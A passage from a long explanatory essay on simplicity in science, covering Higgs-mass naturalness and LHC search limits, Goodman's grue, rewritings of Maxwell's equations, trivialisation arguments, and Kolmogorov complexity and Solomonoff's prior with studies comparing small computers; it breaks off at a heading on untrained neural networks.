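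In quantum theory, the squared mass that experimenters measure is the sum of a starting value, which physicists call the bare value, and corrections from the particles that interact with the Higgs boson. These corrections grow with the square of the cut-off, written Λ, which is the highest energy at which the present theory still holds. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, gives the largest one. Leaving out its sign and a factor close to one, its size is roughly (3/8π²)Λ², or 0.038Λ². The square of the observed mass is 15,625 GeV². (A TeV is 1,000 GeV.)

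| Cut-off Λ | Top-quark correction | Correction divided by (125 GeV)² |
|---|---|---|
| 640 GeV | 1.6 × 10⁴ GeV² | 1 |
| 1 TeV | 3.8 × 10⁴ GeV² | 2.4 |
| 10 TeV | 3.8 × 10⁶ GeV² | 240 |
| Planck scale, 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV | 5.7 × 10³⁶ GeV² | 3.6 × 10³² |

The Planck scale is the energy at which physicists expect gravity to matter for single particles. If the present theory held all the way up to it, the bare value and the correction would have to agree in about their first 32 digits to leave the small remainder we observe. If the theory held only up to 10 TeV, they would have to match to about one part in 240, and if it stopped holding below 1 TeV, they would hardly have to match at all. So physicists who disliked the cancellation expected new particles to change the theory at around 1 TeV.

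Their favourite candidate was supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner. The symmetry ensures that the top quark's partners, called top squarks, produce a correction of the opposite sign, which cancels the part that grows with Λ². The remaining correction grows with the partners' masses, so to keep it small they should be not much heavier than the Higgs boson. Other physicists proposed that the Higgs boson is made of smaller parts, or that space has an extra dimension.

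By other measures, supersymmetry is complicated. It roughly doubles the number of kinds of particle, and its minimal version adds about a hundred free parameters. Many physicists thought naturalness justified these additions, and past experience gave them some support. Similar reasoning had pointed to the charm quark and its approximate mass before experimenters found it in 1974. *Cosmological consequences of spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2025) describes naturalness as a powerful tool for discovery with a good historical record, but adds that nothing guarantees it will keep working at higher energies.

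### What the experiments found

According to *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019), a history of the idea, theorists once predicted that the lightest partner would have a mass of about 100 to 200 GeV. That was low enough for LEP, the LHC's predecessor, to have a chance of detecting it, but neither collider has found a partner.

The latest searches have raised the limits further. The ATLAS Collaboration excluded top squarks with masses up to 1,060 GeV, more than eight times the Higgs mass (*Search for direct pair production of top squarks*, 2026). The CMS Collaboration, which runs the LHC's other large general-purpose experiment, raised one of its earlier limits for charginos, another type of partner, by 320 GeV (*Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states*, 2026). It also excluded a particle predicted by a well-known extra-dimension theory, for masses between 0.5 and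 5.5 TeV (*Search for new particles decaying into top quark-antiquark pairs*, 2026).

All of these limits depend on assumptions. ATLAS assumed that each top squark decays into a top quark and a neutralino, a partner particle that escapes undetected. For some combinations of masses, such events look much like ordinary pairs of top quarks, so the search could have missed a lighter top squark with those masses.

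Other assumptions make the limits weaker than they need to be. When physicists search for squarks, the partners of quarks, they often assume in searches for the lighter quarks' partners that the gluino, the partner of the particle that binds quarks together, is too heavy to matter. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) estimates that if the gluino is up to about three times as heavy as these squarks, existing ATLAS data raise the lower limit on the squarks' mass above 2.4 TeV.

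Conover (2026) reports in *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation* that the LHC shut down in June 2026 for an upgrade and that the improved machine should switch on in 2030. According to *The Super-Composite Higgs* (2026), all known solutions with new particles near the Higgs mass need tuning that is generally worse than one percent.

### How much tuning is there?

A figure like one percent depends on the measure of tuning. The best-known measure, from Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice, is |∂ log m²/∂ log p|, where p is one of the theory's parameters. Physicists usually take m to be the Z boson's mass, which shares an origin with the Higgs boson's mass. They calculate the percentage change in m² when p changes by one percent, repeat this for each parameter and take the largest result. If a one percent change in p changes m² by 100 percent, the measure is 100,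 and physicists call this one percent tuning.

The result can change completely with the choice of parameters. Suppose that m² = a − b, with a = 101 and b = 100 in some unit. Raising a by one percent roughly doubles m², and the measure is 101. Now suppose that a deeper theory has a single parameter p, and sets a = 1.01p and b = p. Then m² = 0.01p, so a one percent change in p changes m² by one percent, and the measure is 1. Both theories give the same mass, so whether a physicist reports severe tuning or none depends on whether they know the deeper theory.

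George Anderson and Diego Castaño objected in 1995 that the Barbieri–Giudice measure also fails to distinguish tuning from ordinary sensitivity. If one quantity is the hundredth power of another, the measure is 100 at every value, although nothing cancels. *Can blind spots save neutralino dark matter in natural supersymmetry models?* (2026) uses an alternative called Δ_EW, which compares the separate contributions to the Z mass at low energies. Some versions of supersymmetry still count as natural by that measure.

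The size of the correction also depends on the energy at which the partners acquire their masses. A common rough estimate of the correction left by top squarks is (3/8π²) × 2M² × ln(Λ/M), where M is the mass of each of the two top squarks and Λ is now that energy. For M = 1,060 GeV, the correction is about 12 times the squared Higgs mass if Λ is 10 TeV, and about 160 times if Λ is 10¹⁶ GeV. The same experimental limit can therefore look like mild or severe tuning, depending on Λ.

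### Defenders and critics of naturalness

Some physicists deny that the LHC was a decisive test. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) argues that physicists expected partner particles at about 1 TeV because the cancellations start to seem uncomfortable at that mass. If they had asked at what mass the cancellations become clearly unacceptable, the answer might have been 1,000 TeV, far beyond the LHC's reach. *The Super-Composite Higgs* adds that supersymmetry or a composite Higgs boson could still explain most of the gap between the Higgs mass and the Planck scale, even if new particles begin at several TeV. These points are fair, but they make naturalness harder to refute because physicists have not agreed on how much tuning would count against it.

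*Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) argues that naturalness is more than a matter of taste. It bases this on the autonomy of scales, the idea that what happens at large distances doesn't depend sensitively on details at very small ones, which is why chemists can ignore quarks. A Higgs mass that depended on the thirty-second digit of some quantity at the Planck scale would be a striking exception. On this view, a non-human physicist would also have a practical reason to value naturalness, because autonomy of scales lets an inquirer understand part of the world before understanding all of it. That reason would be weaker for a mind that could calculate everything from the smallest scale up.

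Critics doubt that there is a problem to solve. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that naturalness is ill-defined. The 2019 defence replies that most of her objections concern a different version of it. *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024) calls the attempt to restore naturalness with new particles a pseudo-problem. It accepts that the Higgs mass violates the autonomy of scales, and treats this as a discovery about the world. *Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?* (2009) traces the history of the technical definitions and concludes that naturalness has no objective definition. It describes the principle as a rule of thumb shaped by physicists' history and community.

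Part of the dispute is about whether the cancellation is real. Nobody can measure the bare value and the correction separately, and some methods of calculation never produce a term in Λ², so they involve no near-cancellation of two enormous numbers. Physicists who think it is real answer that any heavy undiscovered particle that interacts with the Higgs boson would add a correction proportional to the square of its own mass, whatever the method. That is right if such particles exist, but no one knows whether they do.

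The LHC could in principle have produced clear evidence for or against naturalness. *On the eve of the LHC* (2008) proposed that discovering split supersymmetry, in which many of the partners are very heavy, would count as direct evidence against it. The LHC has found neither split supersymmetry nor the natural version, so physicists have had to judge naturalness by the lack of a discovery, which is weaker evidence than the planetary tables that persuaded Crüger. Interest in the theories that naturalness inspired has still declined, as *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* acknowledges, and McAllister's model would predict such a decline after a run of failures.

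## Rewriting a theory in another vocabulary until it looks simple

A theory's simplicity may depend on its vocabulary, much as the apparent tuning of the Higgs mass depends on the choice of parameters. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman used two invented colour words to argue that the form of a language can't determine which of two theories is simpler.

### Grue and bleen

Goodman's words "grue" and "bleen" depend on a future date, say 1 January 2100. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. The definition of bleen is the same, with green and blue swapped.

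Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The statements "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well. But an emerald that a miner digs up in 2101 would be green if the first statement is true and blue if the second is.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the vocabulary you start from. He was answering the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define our word "green".

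| | First examined before 2100 | Not examined before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

We would have to define "green" for these people as grue for things examined before 2100 and bleen for everything else, and "blue" as bleen for things examined before 2100 and grue for everything else. In their language, our words are the ones that need a date. These definitions have the same form as our definitions of "grue" and "bleen", and "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green". Each group will find its own statement simpler, and we can't determine which group is right with a measure based only on form.

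Philosophers had known since Hume that a pattern can continue in more than one way. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, says that Goodman's new contribution was the matching definitions of "green" and "grue", which seem to turn any argument for "green" into an equally good argument for "grue".

One way to break the symmetry between the two languages is to look at how people apply their words. *Goodman Paradox, Hume's Problem, Goodman-Kripke Paradox* points out that someone can tell that a thing is green without knowing the time, but not that it is grue. A green detector needs only a light sensor, while a grue detector also needs a clock. But speakers of the other language might also have their own words for "clock" and "change", and might insist that our green detector is the one that changes in 2100.

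Norton extends this reply by asking what would happen if someone translated the whole of science. He uses a similar example that is easier to work out. Suppose that at midnight every length doubles, every process takes twice as long and every mass halves. Light from the Sun still takes 496 seconds to reach us by the slower clocks and still covers 149 million of the longer kilometres. The light from an emerald drops from 550 terahertz, which is green, to 275, which is infrared, but every eye, prism and colour chart changes to match. Norton leaves out gravity, which would reveal the change because the gravitational constant would come out four times as large. Without gravity, no measurement could show that anything had happened. Norton concludes that the two descriptions are almost certainly of the same world in different units.

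The same reasoning applies to a mind that thinks in terms of grue. If it has adjusted the rest of its science to match, it expects the same experiences in 2101 as we do, and its theory is ours in a strange notation. If it has kept the rest of our physics, its prediction conflicts with other things we know, such as the fact that gems of one type generally have the same physical properties, including colour. Norton thinks facts like this, rather than a universal rule about form, justify our expectation that the next emerald will be green.

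### Quine and Lewis on similarity

In 1969 the philosopher W. V. Quine tried to explain why people find green more natural than grue. He argued that every learner needs an inborn sense of which things resemble each other, and that evolution fitted ours to the world. Creatures whose groupings led them to false expectations tended to die before they could reproduce.

Quine's evolutionary account explains why our groupings have worked, but it doesn't quite explain why we prefer green to grue. None of our ancestors lived past 2100, so those who expected green emeralds and those who expected grue ones would have survived equally well. Selection could at most have favoured green indirectly, perhaps because an eye that doesn't track the date is easier to evolve. Quine accepted that his explanation relied on biology, which relies on induction, and he did not offer it as proof that the future will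 resemble the past.

A mind that didn't evolve may not share our sense of similarity. But Quine's argument applies to any process that discards failures. If engineers train a program and keep only the versions that predict well, its groupings should suit the tasks they used, whether or not those groupings match ours. Quine also noticed that colour, though prominent in human experience, matters little in fundamental physics. Scientists have had to replace many of their inborn groupings with better ones, and a mind without human eyes might have fewer to replace.

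David Lewis's answer is that some properties are natural whether or not anyone has a word for them. Which properties are natural doesn't depend on a mind's history, so a mind that never evolved would face the same standard as we do, and it would be mistaken about the world if it treated grue things as alike.

Lewis wanted such a standard because he thought the laws of nature are the principles of whichever true account of the world best combines simplicity with informativeness. He saw that free choice of vocabulary would make this idea useless. For any theory, we can invent a predicate F that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false. The whole theory then becomes "everything is F". Lewis therefore proposed comparing theories only when they are written in words for perfectly natural properties, which rules out F.

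It is unclear how anyone could find out which properties are natural. Lewis relied on physics to discover them, but physicists choose their theories partly for simplicity. If simplicity counts only in the right vocabulary, they need to know that vocabulary before they can judge the theories. Two minds might each build a successful physics, assume that its basic terms name the natural properties, and find their own theory simpler. Lewis could say that at most one of them was right about what is natural, but neither could check this independently.

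### Maxwell's equations and Feynman's U = 0

Physicists face the same problem when they choose quantities. *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) quotes a warning that "simple" means "simple to us, when stated in terms of our concepts". The same passage raises the question of whether some laws, such as the inverse-square law, might be simple however we formulate them.

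We can make Asaph Hall's law of gravity, which has an exponent of 2.00000016, look simpler by redefining distance. If we define "stretched distance" as ordinary distance to the power 1.00000008, Hall's law becomes an exact inverse-square law, and Newton's law gets the untidy exponent 1.99999984. But stretched distances don't add the way ordinary distances do. Two one-metre rods laid end to end would measure slightly more than two stretched metres. A physicist who tidied Hall's law in this way would therefore have to complicate geometry.

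Electromagnetism has had a longer series of rewritings. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell stated his theory in twenty equations for twenty unknown quantities. He wrote a separate equation for each direction in space, so eighteen of the twenty came in sets of three. In the 1880s Oliver Heaviside used vector notation, which represents a quantity that has a direction by a single symbol, and reduced the list to four. One of the four relates the electric field E to the magnetic field B:

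∇ × E = −∂B/∂t

In words, a changing magnetic field comes with an electric field that circulates around it. This is still three equations, one for each direction, and the first of them is

∂E_z/∂y − ∂E_y/∂z = −∂B_x/∂t

Another of the four expands into three, and the remaining two are single equations, which makes eight. Heaviside reduced the twenty equations to eight by removing some of Maxwell's quantities and leaving relations such as Ohm's law out of the main list. Vector notation then reduced the eight to four.

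After Einstein's work on relativity, physicists combined the six components of the two fields into one table of numbers, F, with an entry for each pair of directions in space and time. In this notation, two equations are enough. One relates F to electric charges and currents, and the other restricts how F can vary across space and time. Written out in full, each gives four independent equations, so the total is eight again.

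| Version | Equations as usually written | Equations when written out |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, 1865 | 20 | 20 |
| Vectors | 4 | 8 |
| Space and time combined | 2 | 8 |

Reducing Maxwell's four equations to two therefore removes no assumptions, but it is more than an abbreviation. Many conceivable laws, including Newton's law of gravity, do not fit the combined notation. Its fit with Maxwell's equations is a fact about electromagnetism, connected with how the laws look to moving observers.

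In lectures at Caltech in the early 1960s, the physicist Richard Feynman showed how to shorten physics much further without learning anything. He defined a quantity U, the "unworldliness" of a situation. To calculate it, we take each law, subtract one side from the other, square the result and add up all the squares:

U = (F − ma)² + (∇·E − ρ)² + …

Here F is a force (no longer the table of fields), m a mass, a an acceleration and ρ the density of electric charge, in suitable units. Suppose a force of 6 newtons acts on a mass of 2 kilograms. If the acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, the first term is zero. An acceleration of 4 would break Newton's law, and the first term would be (6 − 8)², or 4. Since no square is negative, the terms can't cancel, so U is zero only if every law holds, and the equation U = 0 then contains all of physics.

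U = 0 looks simple because the complexity is in the definition of U. Each newly discovered law makes the definition longer, but the equation still has three symbols. False theories can be written this way too. If we build U from Ptolemy's rules for the planets instead of Newton's, we still get U = 0. Every theory has the same length in this notation, so we can't use that length to judge which theory is simpler.

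Other short formulas fall between these cases. *On making physics relevant to society in general and to scientists* (2022) presents a compact formula for all known microscopic physics and uses it to show that a simple law need not be easy to work with. A reader can at least pick out the parts that stand for space and time, matter and the fundamental forces, but the formula also depends on definitions given elsewhere. The physicist Scorzato (2016), in *A simple model of scientific progress*, notes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and their forces, has about thirty free parameters and a formula that is rather long when written in full.

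### Can every theory be made trivial?

Scorzato (2012), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, sets out the trivialisation argument, which is the general version of Feynman's trick. If the shortest known statement of a theory takes ten thousand characters, we can invent a language that is the same as the old one except that a single character, Σ, stands for the whole statement. The theory is then one character long. This works whatever the theory claims, so every theory is simple in some language.

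The argument affects other measures too. In the spring example, we can define the "adjusted weight" as the value that the ninth-degree polynomial gives for each ordinary weight. The spring's stretch then equals the adjusted weight, so the graph of one against the other is a straight line with no free parameters. We could add the length of the new language's definitions, in bits, to the length of the theory, but people who grew up with adjusted weights might ask why we don't also add the length of a definition of ordinary weight to ours.

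The difficulty of measuring Σ is not a sufficient objection either. Scorzato considers the same objection to his own version of the trick, a law Ξ = 0 in which one number encodes all the equations of the Standard Model and general relativity. If we know each equation to three digits, and the mismatches in three of them are 0.412, 0.057 and 0.900, we can pack them into the single number 0.412057900. Measuring this number would be difficult, but so is building the Large Hadron Collider and interpreting its collisions.

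Scorzato answers that such terms generally cannot be measured, even in principle. A direct measurement gives a value with a margin of error, and so a single unbroken interval. A thermometer might show that a gas is between 30.1 and 30.2 °C. If a report gave the temperature as either 29.31 or 32.05 °C, each to within a hundredth of a degree, we would assume someone had made a mistake and repeat the measurement. Scorzato therefore requires a theory to include enough measurable terms to connect its laws with observations, and he counts the definitions of those terms as part of the theory's length.

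He shows what this rules out with a ball on a mushroom-shaped billiard table, which has a curved cap on a rectangular stem. The ball bounces off the walls without losing speed. In ordinary terms, the law of its motion is

H = p²/2m + V

where H is the energy, p the momentum and m the mass, and V is zero on the table and infinite outside it. Scorzato estimates that the formulas take about 35 characters, plus a few more for the shape of the table. Now let ξ stand for the position and momentum that the ball had at a chosen starting time. Since the ball's past never changes, the whole law becomes "ξ = constant".

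To test this very short law, we need to connect it with something we can observe. We could keep ordinary position as the measurable term, but then the theory must include a formula for calculating position from ξ at each later time, and that formula gets longer with every bounce. Or we could measure ξ directly. The motion is chaotic, so paths that begin close together soon separate. If the gap between neighbouring paths doubled at each bounce, two balls that started a thousandth of a millimetre apart would be about a millimetre apart after ten bounces. If an instrument then located a ball to within a millimetre, the ball could have started in any of many separate slivers, each about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. This is a worse version of the problem with the thermometer report with two temperatures. To keep the theory's accuracy, we would need new measurable terms for each later time,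 so the list of terms would grow with the data.

The example shows that the trivialisation argument has a gap, because nobody has shown that the one-character version of a theory can always use measurable terms. The example doesn't rule this out, and Scorzato accepts that some other choice of terms might work even for the billiard. He argues that anyone who claims to have a trivial formulation should produce it.

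He also accepts that his requirement doesn't rule out grue, since people can measure it with their eyes and a clock. It doesn't rule out the adjusted weight either, because anyone can calculate it from the ordinary weight. He allows that a suitable vocabulary might make Ptolemy's astronomy very concise, because the idealised solar system is regular rather than chaotic. On his account, the limit applies only to theories with many complicated consequences, which include most of modern physics but not the small examples that philosophers usually argue about.

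### Minds with other instruments

If measurable terms limit what counts as simple, a mind that could measure different things might have different limits. Scorzato allows for some of this, since he expects new techniques to make some unmeasurable terms measurable, and he observes that scientists can agree about what they see only on the assumption that people perceive in much the same way.

Many such differences would hardly matter. A creature that navigates by echoes might measure the delay of an echo where we measure distance. In still air, a small range of delays corresponds to a small range of distances, so one short formula is enough to replace either term with the other. Stretched distance is just as easy to measure, and the only reason to reject it is that it makes other parts of physics awkward.

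Finer instruments would not solve the problem with the very short law of the billiard ball. If the distance between neighbouring paths doubles at each bounce, a mind that measured position to a millionth of a millimetre instead of a millimetre would gain only about twenty bounces before ξ became unmeasurable again. Physical detectors respond to what is near them in ordinary space, but a detector for ξ would have to react in the same way to balls in widely separated parts of the table, and differently to balls almost touching. If our physics is right about how forces work, any mind would face that obstacle, even though one that had somehow learned to perceive ξ might regard its own readings as unbroken intervals and ours as scattered.

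A different mind could more easily have a different stock of languages. Scorzato defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest equivalent formulation in the languages available, and he accepts that this length depends strongly on which languages we can conceive. Another mind might find a short formulation, with measurable terms, that no human has thought of. When two theories are about equally long, Scorzato recommends suspending judgement, because an overlooked formulation could change which one is simpler.

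Large differences in simplicity are harder to reverse by changing vocabulary. Physicists have constructed rivals to general relativity that match its predictions as closely as anyone can measure, but the only known way to write many of them is as Einstein's theory with extra terms. A mind that found a shorter way to write general relativity would shorten those rivals too. It would still count Einstein's theory as simpler unless its language also let it write the rivals without the extra terms.

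## Measuring simplicity by program length: which computer?

Changing the language can shorten one theory more than another, but only up to a limit. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved that this limit exists for any two general-purpose programming languages. They measured the length of a description as the length of a program, so choosing a language meant choosing a computer.

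### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print "ab" a million times. A program that prints a million random letters has to contain more or less all of them. For a computer U, the definition is

K_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

where |p| is the length of the program p, and U(p) = x means that U prints x and stops when it runs p. The computer must be universal, which means that it can imitate any other computer if it gets the right instructions. To apply this to science, we write the observations as a long string of zeros and ones and treat each theory as a program that predicts them.

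Solomonoff used program lengths to assign a prior probability, the probability a hypothesis has before any data come in. Suppose we choose U's input by tossing a coin. The chance that the first ten tosses spell out a particular ten-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and each extra bit halves it. Solomonoff's prior for a string b adds up these chances:

λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ))

The sum covers every program ρ that makes U print a string beginning with b, except those that only add unused bits to a shorter one, and ℓ(ρ) is the length of ρ. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the formula contains two assumptions: a string deserves a higher probability if shorter programs produce it, and also if more programs do.

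The prior can be used to predict the next bit. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, a 10-bit program that prints 0 next and a 13-bit program that prints 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9.

### How much the computer can matter

The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing computers, and its proof is short. Let V be another universal computer. Since U can imitate V, there is some string t, the translator, that makes U treat everything after it as a program for V. If we put t in front of V's shortest program for x, U will print x. U's shortest program for x therefore can't be longer than this combination:

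K_U(x) ≤ |t| + K_V(x)

A translator in the other direction gives the same result with U and V exchanged. The two complexities of x therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator, however long x is.

According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could single out a particular computer "without explicit arbitrariness", but he thought the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was unique for practical purposes. A fixed difference between computers hardly matters for a text as long as a novel, but it could matter a great deal for the laws of physics, which are much shorter.

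Suppose theory A takes 2,000 bits on our computer and theory B takes 2,040, and the translators between our computer and another take 500 bits in each direction.

| | Our computer | Possible range on the other computer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 2,000 bits | 1,500 to 2,500 bits |
| Theory B | 2,040 bits | 1,540 to 2,540 bits |

On the other computer, B could be as short as 1,540 bits and A as long as 2,500, making B 960 bits shorter. Such a computer would have about 500 bits of B built into its design and would need a 500-bit preamble for almost everything else. The order is certain to be the same on both computers only if the gap on ours is more than 1,000 bits.

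In Solomonoff's prior, a gap of 40 bits favours A by about a trillion to one, and a gap of 960 bits favours B by about 10²⁸⁹ to one. Data can overcome odds this large. If A gives each actual observation twice the probability that B does, each observation shifts the odds one bit towards A. After 960 observations the two theories are level on the computer that favoured B, and after that A is ahead on both computers. But if A and B are empirically equivalent, like Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether, they give every observation the same probability, so the original odds never change. Users of the two computers could then disagree forever about which theory to prefer.

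An estimate of 500 bits for a translator may be too low. In *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024) describe a small programming language called IMP2. One of their examples, a five-line program that multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, takes about 600 bits in their encoding. A more compact encoding would shorten it, but a translator has to imitate a whole computer, which is a more complex task.

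### The search for a natural computer

The theorem would matter less if one computer were clearly the right one to use. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how a poor choice can make a random string count as simple. If s is a string recording a million coin tosses, the shortest program for s on an ordinary computer will almost certainly be about a million bits long. But we could build a second computer that prints s if its input is 0. If its input starts with 1, it ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. This second computer is also universal, and on it the complexity of s is one bit. The complexity of every other string is at most one bit more than before.

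Most people would say the second computer is rigged, and Müller looked for a way to express this mathematically. He noticed that the rigged computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary one needs all million bits of s to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural computers are generally the ones that are hard to imitate.

To turn this idea into a measure, Müller considered a random walk among all universal computers. After reading one random bit, a computer handles the rest of its input just as some other computer would handle a fresh input, so the walk counts as having moved to that other computer. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer in the long run, these shares could serve as degrees of naturalness. A rigged computer would get a tiny share, because the walk could reach it from an ordinary one only through a long and unlikely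 series of bits.

He proved that no such stable shares exist by constructing an infinite series of universal computers, each a slightly altered copy of the one before. The first moves on to the second unless its next bit is 0, the second moves on to the third unless its next two bits are both 0, and so on. The chance of following the series forever is at least ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.29. Since the walk can always leave and never return, its long-run share of time at any one computer is zero.

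Some smaller families of computers do have stable shares, but someone has to choose the family. Müller shows that for every family that works, there is another that works equally well, in which each computer scrambles its output by some fixed rule. He compares this with two physicists describing a box of gas, one listing the particles' positions first and the other their velocities. Each will find some states of the gas easier to describe than the other does, and the theory of computation gives no reason to prefer either format. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer must fail.

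The random walk result is a theorem, but this wider conclusion rests on an argument that assumes no way of encoding the world is better than the rest. David Lewis could have replied that the right encoding is the one that uses his natural properties. That would avoid Müller's argument, but only by bringing in a standard from outside mathematics. We also cannot pick the computer with the shortest description, because we would need a computer to measure the descriptions, and an engineer could design one on which its own description was the shortest.

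Another proposal is to use a human brain as the reference machine. A person in an empty room with an endless notebook would read instructions in English and write down a prediction of what someone will observe. With unlimited time and patience, the person could follow any program step by step, so the setup counts as a universal computer. A theory would then be simple if it took few words to explain to a person.

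One objection is that "the neighbour is a witch, and she did it" would become a very short theory, but this is less serious than it looks. The instructions must still lead the person to write down the actual observations. The person couldn't work those out from the witch theory alone, so the instructions would have to spell out most of the details.

A better objection is that a brain is already full of information about the world. A prior should describe what to believe before seeing the evidence, but an adult brain has been collecting evidence for decades, so using it as a starting point would count some evidence twice. A brain also looks rigged under Müller's test. A person can imitate a simple computer after reading a page of instructions, but a simple computer would need an enormous description of a particular person's brain to imitate that person. And the proposal can't show that other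 minds would share our standards, because it makes human judgements of simplicity correct by definition, and an alien could do the same with its own brain.

### Neth's dilemma

Supporters of Solomonoff's method often reply that the choice of computer stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth accepts that the choice matters at first. If we have seen ten zeros, the shortest program that fits them on what he calls a "natural" machine will print zeros forever. On a "gruesome" machine, named after Goodman's grue, the shortest program will print ten zeros and then ones. Solomonoff's prior doesn't determine which machine to use, so it doesn't explain why we should expect the next emerald to be green.

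The reply relies on the invariance theorem. If the translator from one computer to another takes 500 bits, the first computer's prior for any string is at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the second's. That fraction is tiny but never zero, so neither prior rules out anything the other allows. A standard theorem of Bayesian statistics then implies that the two priors' predictions will almost surely converge.

Solomonoff's prior also has a separate problem, which is that no algorithm can calculate it. To find the shortest program for a string, we would have to know whether each shorter program will ever print it. Some of these programs will still be running after a year, and there is no general method for finding out whether they will ever stop. The usual reply is to approximate, for example by ending the search after a fixed time and using the shortest program found so far. (Other measures count running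 time as part of a theory's complexity.)

Neth argues that each reply weakens the other. The convergence theorem applies to the exact priors, which nobody can use, and it may not hold for the approximations. To show this, he uses an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any method of prediction that a computer can carry out, a computer can also generate a sequence that the method predicts badly. Before each new bit, the computer calculates the probability that the method gives to 1. If that probability is below one half, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The method never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

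Another computable method may give that same sequence a positive probability, and then the two methods' predictions need not converge. Neth's simplest example is a method that treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin. Applied to this method, Putnam's recipe produces an endless string of zeros. A second method gives that string a probability of one from the start. After a million zeros, the first method still gives the next zero a probability of one half, while the second gives it a probability of one.

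Nobody would offer either of these as a serious approximation to Solomonoff's prior, but Neth claims only that convergence is not guaranteed. We could restore the guarantee by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But we would have to exclude some computable patterns before seeing any data, and the method was meant to detect all of them.

A supporter could also say that the exact prior represents what a reasoner believes and that the approximations are just tools for working it out. Neth doubts this is possible, because any physical reasoner can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. If he is right, the dilemma also applies to a superintelligence. It could search much longer than we can for short programs, but its predictions would still come from one computable approximation among many, and no theorem guarantees that its approximation will eventually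 agree with ours.

### Do different small computers agree?

Mathematics puts no limit on how much two computers' measures of simplicity can differ, but perhaps the measures tend to be similar for computers that people would actually build. Researchers have tested this with very short strings. They rely on another theorem, that the strings random programs print most often are also, up to a constant, the ones with the shortest programs. So they run every small program, count the outputs and treat the most frequent strings as the simplest.

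Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, covered all 11,019,960,576 Turing machines with four states and two symbols, far more than Minsky and Bobrow had. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, extended this to the more than 26 trillion machines with five states. They used symmetries to avoid running most of the machines and ran the rest for at most 500 steps, but the calculation still took 25 processors 18 days.

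The rankings look sensible to a human eye. Among strings of seven bits, 0000000 and 1111111 ranked as the simplest, and 1010101 was also near the simple end. The most complex group contained irregular strings such as 1110100. The four-state and five-state machines largely agreed. For the 1,832 strings that both sets printed, the rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking therefore stays fairly stable as the machines get bigger, but they all have the same basic design, so this result doesn't test whether a different kind of computer would give the same ranking.

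Other studies compared different designs of computer. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) compared Turing machines with cellular automata, rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. The two rankings of four-bit strings were strongly correlated, although some strings changed places. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) reports that models of computation with very different descriptions and abilities also produce similar distributions. Zenil's review, *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020), adds that the agreement holds at least for the most frequent strings, and that the reason is an open question.

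Leyva-Acosta and her colleagues put this to a harder test with IMP2, which resembles the languages that human programmers use. They ran every IMP2 program of up to 40 bits, about 2.2 trillion programs, which together printed every string of up to six bits. The correlation with the Turing machines was 0.85 over all these strings, but it was zero among strings of the same length, for every length they tested from three bits to six.

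The strings' lengths explain the high overall correlation. If two lists of the 126 strings of one to six bits both put shorter strings first but are otherwise unrelated, the expected correlation between them is also 0.85. The rankings from the two kinds of computer therefore both treated longer strings as more complex, but apparently had nothing else in common.

The disagreement seems to come from how IMP2 produces its output. An IMP2 program stores numbers in memory, and at the end the computer converts each number to the string at that position in a standard list. The strings early in this list are also the ones IMP2 prints most often. Among strings of six bits, 000000 comes first in the list and 111111 comes last, whereas the two are equally simple on the Turing machines. A convention for reading the output has changed which strings count as simple, much like the choice of format for the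 box of gas.

Leyva-Acosta and colleagues suggest that IMP2's results might come to match those of the Turing machines if someone ran much longer programs, and they accept that some of their design choices may have made IMP2 less natural. Both possibilities are consistent with the invariance theorem, which gives no useful bound for six-bit strings when translators take hundreds of bits. Scientific theories are much longer than six bits, so these experiments don't show how different computers would rank them. But they do show that two reasonable computers can give similar results for length and still differ on pattern, which is closer to what scientists mean when they call a theory simple.

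### Untrained neural networks

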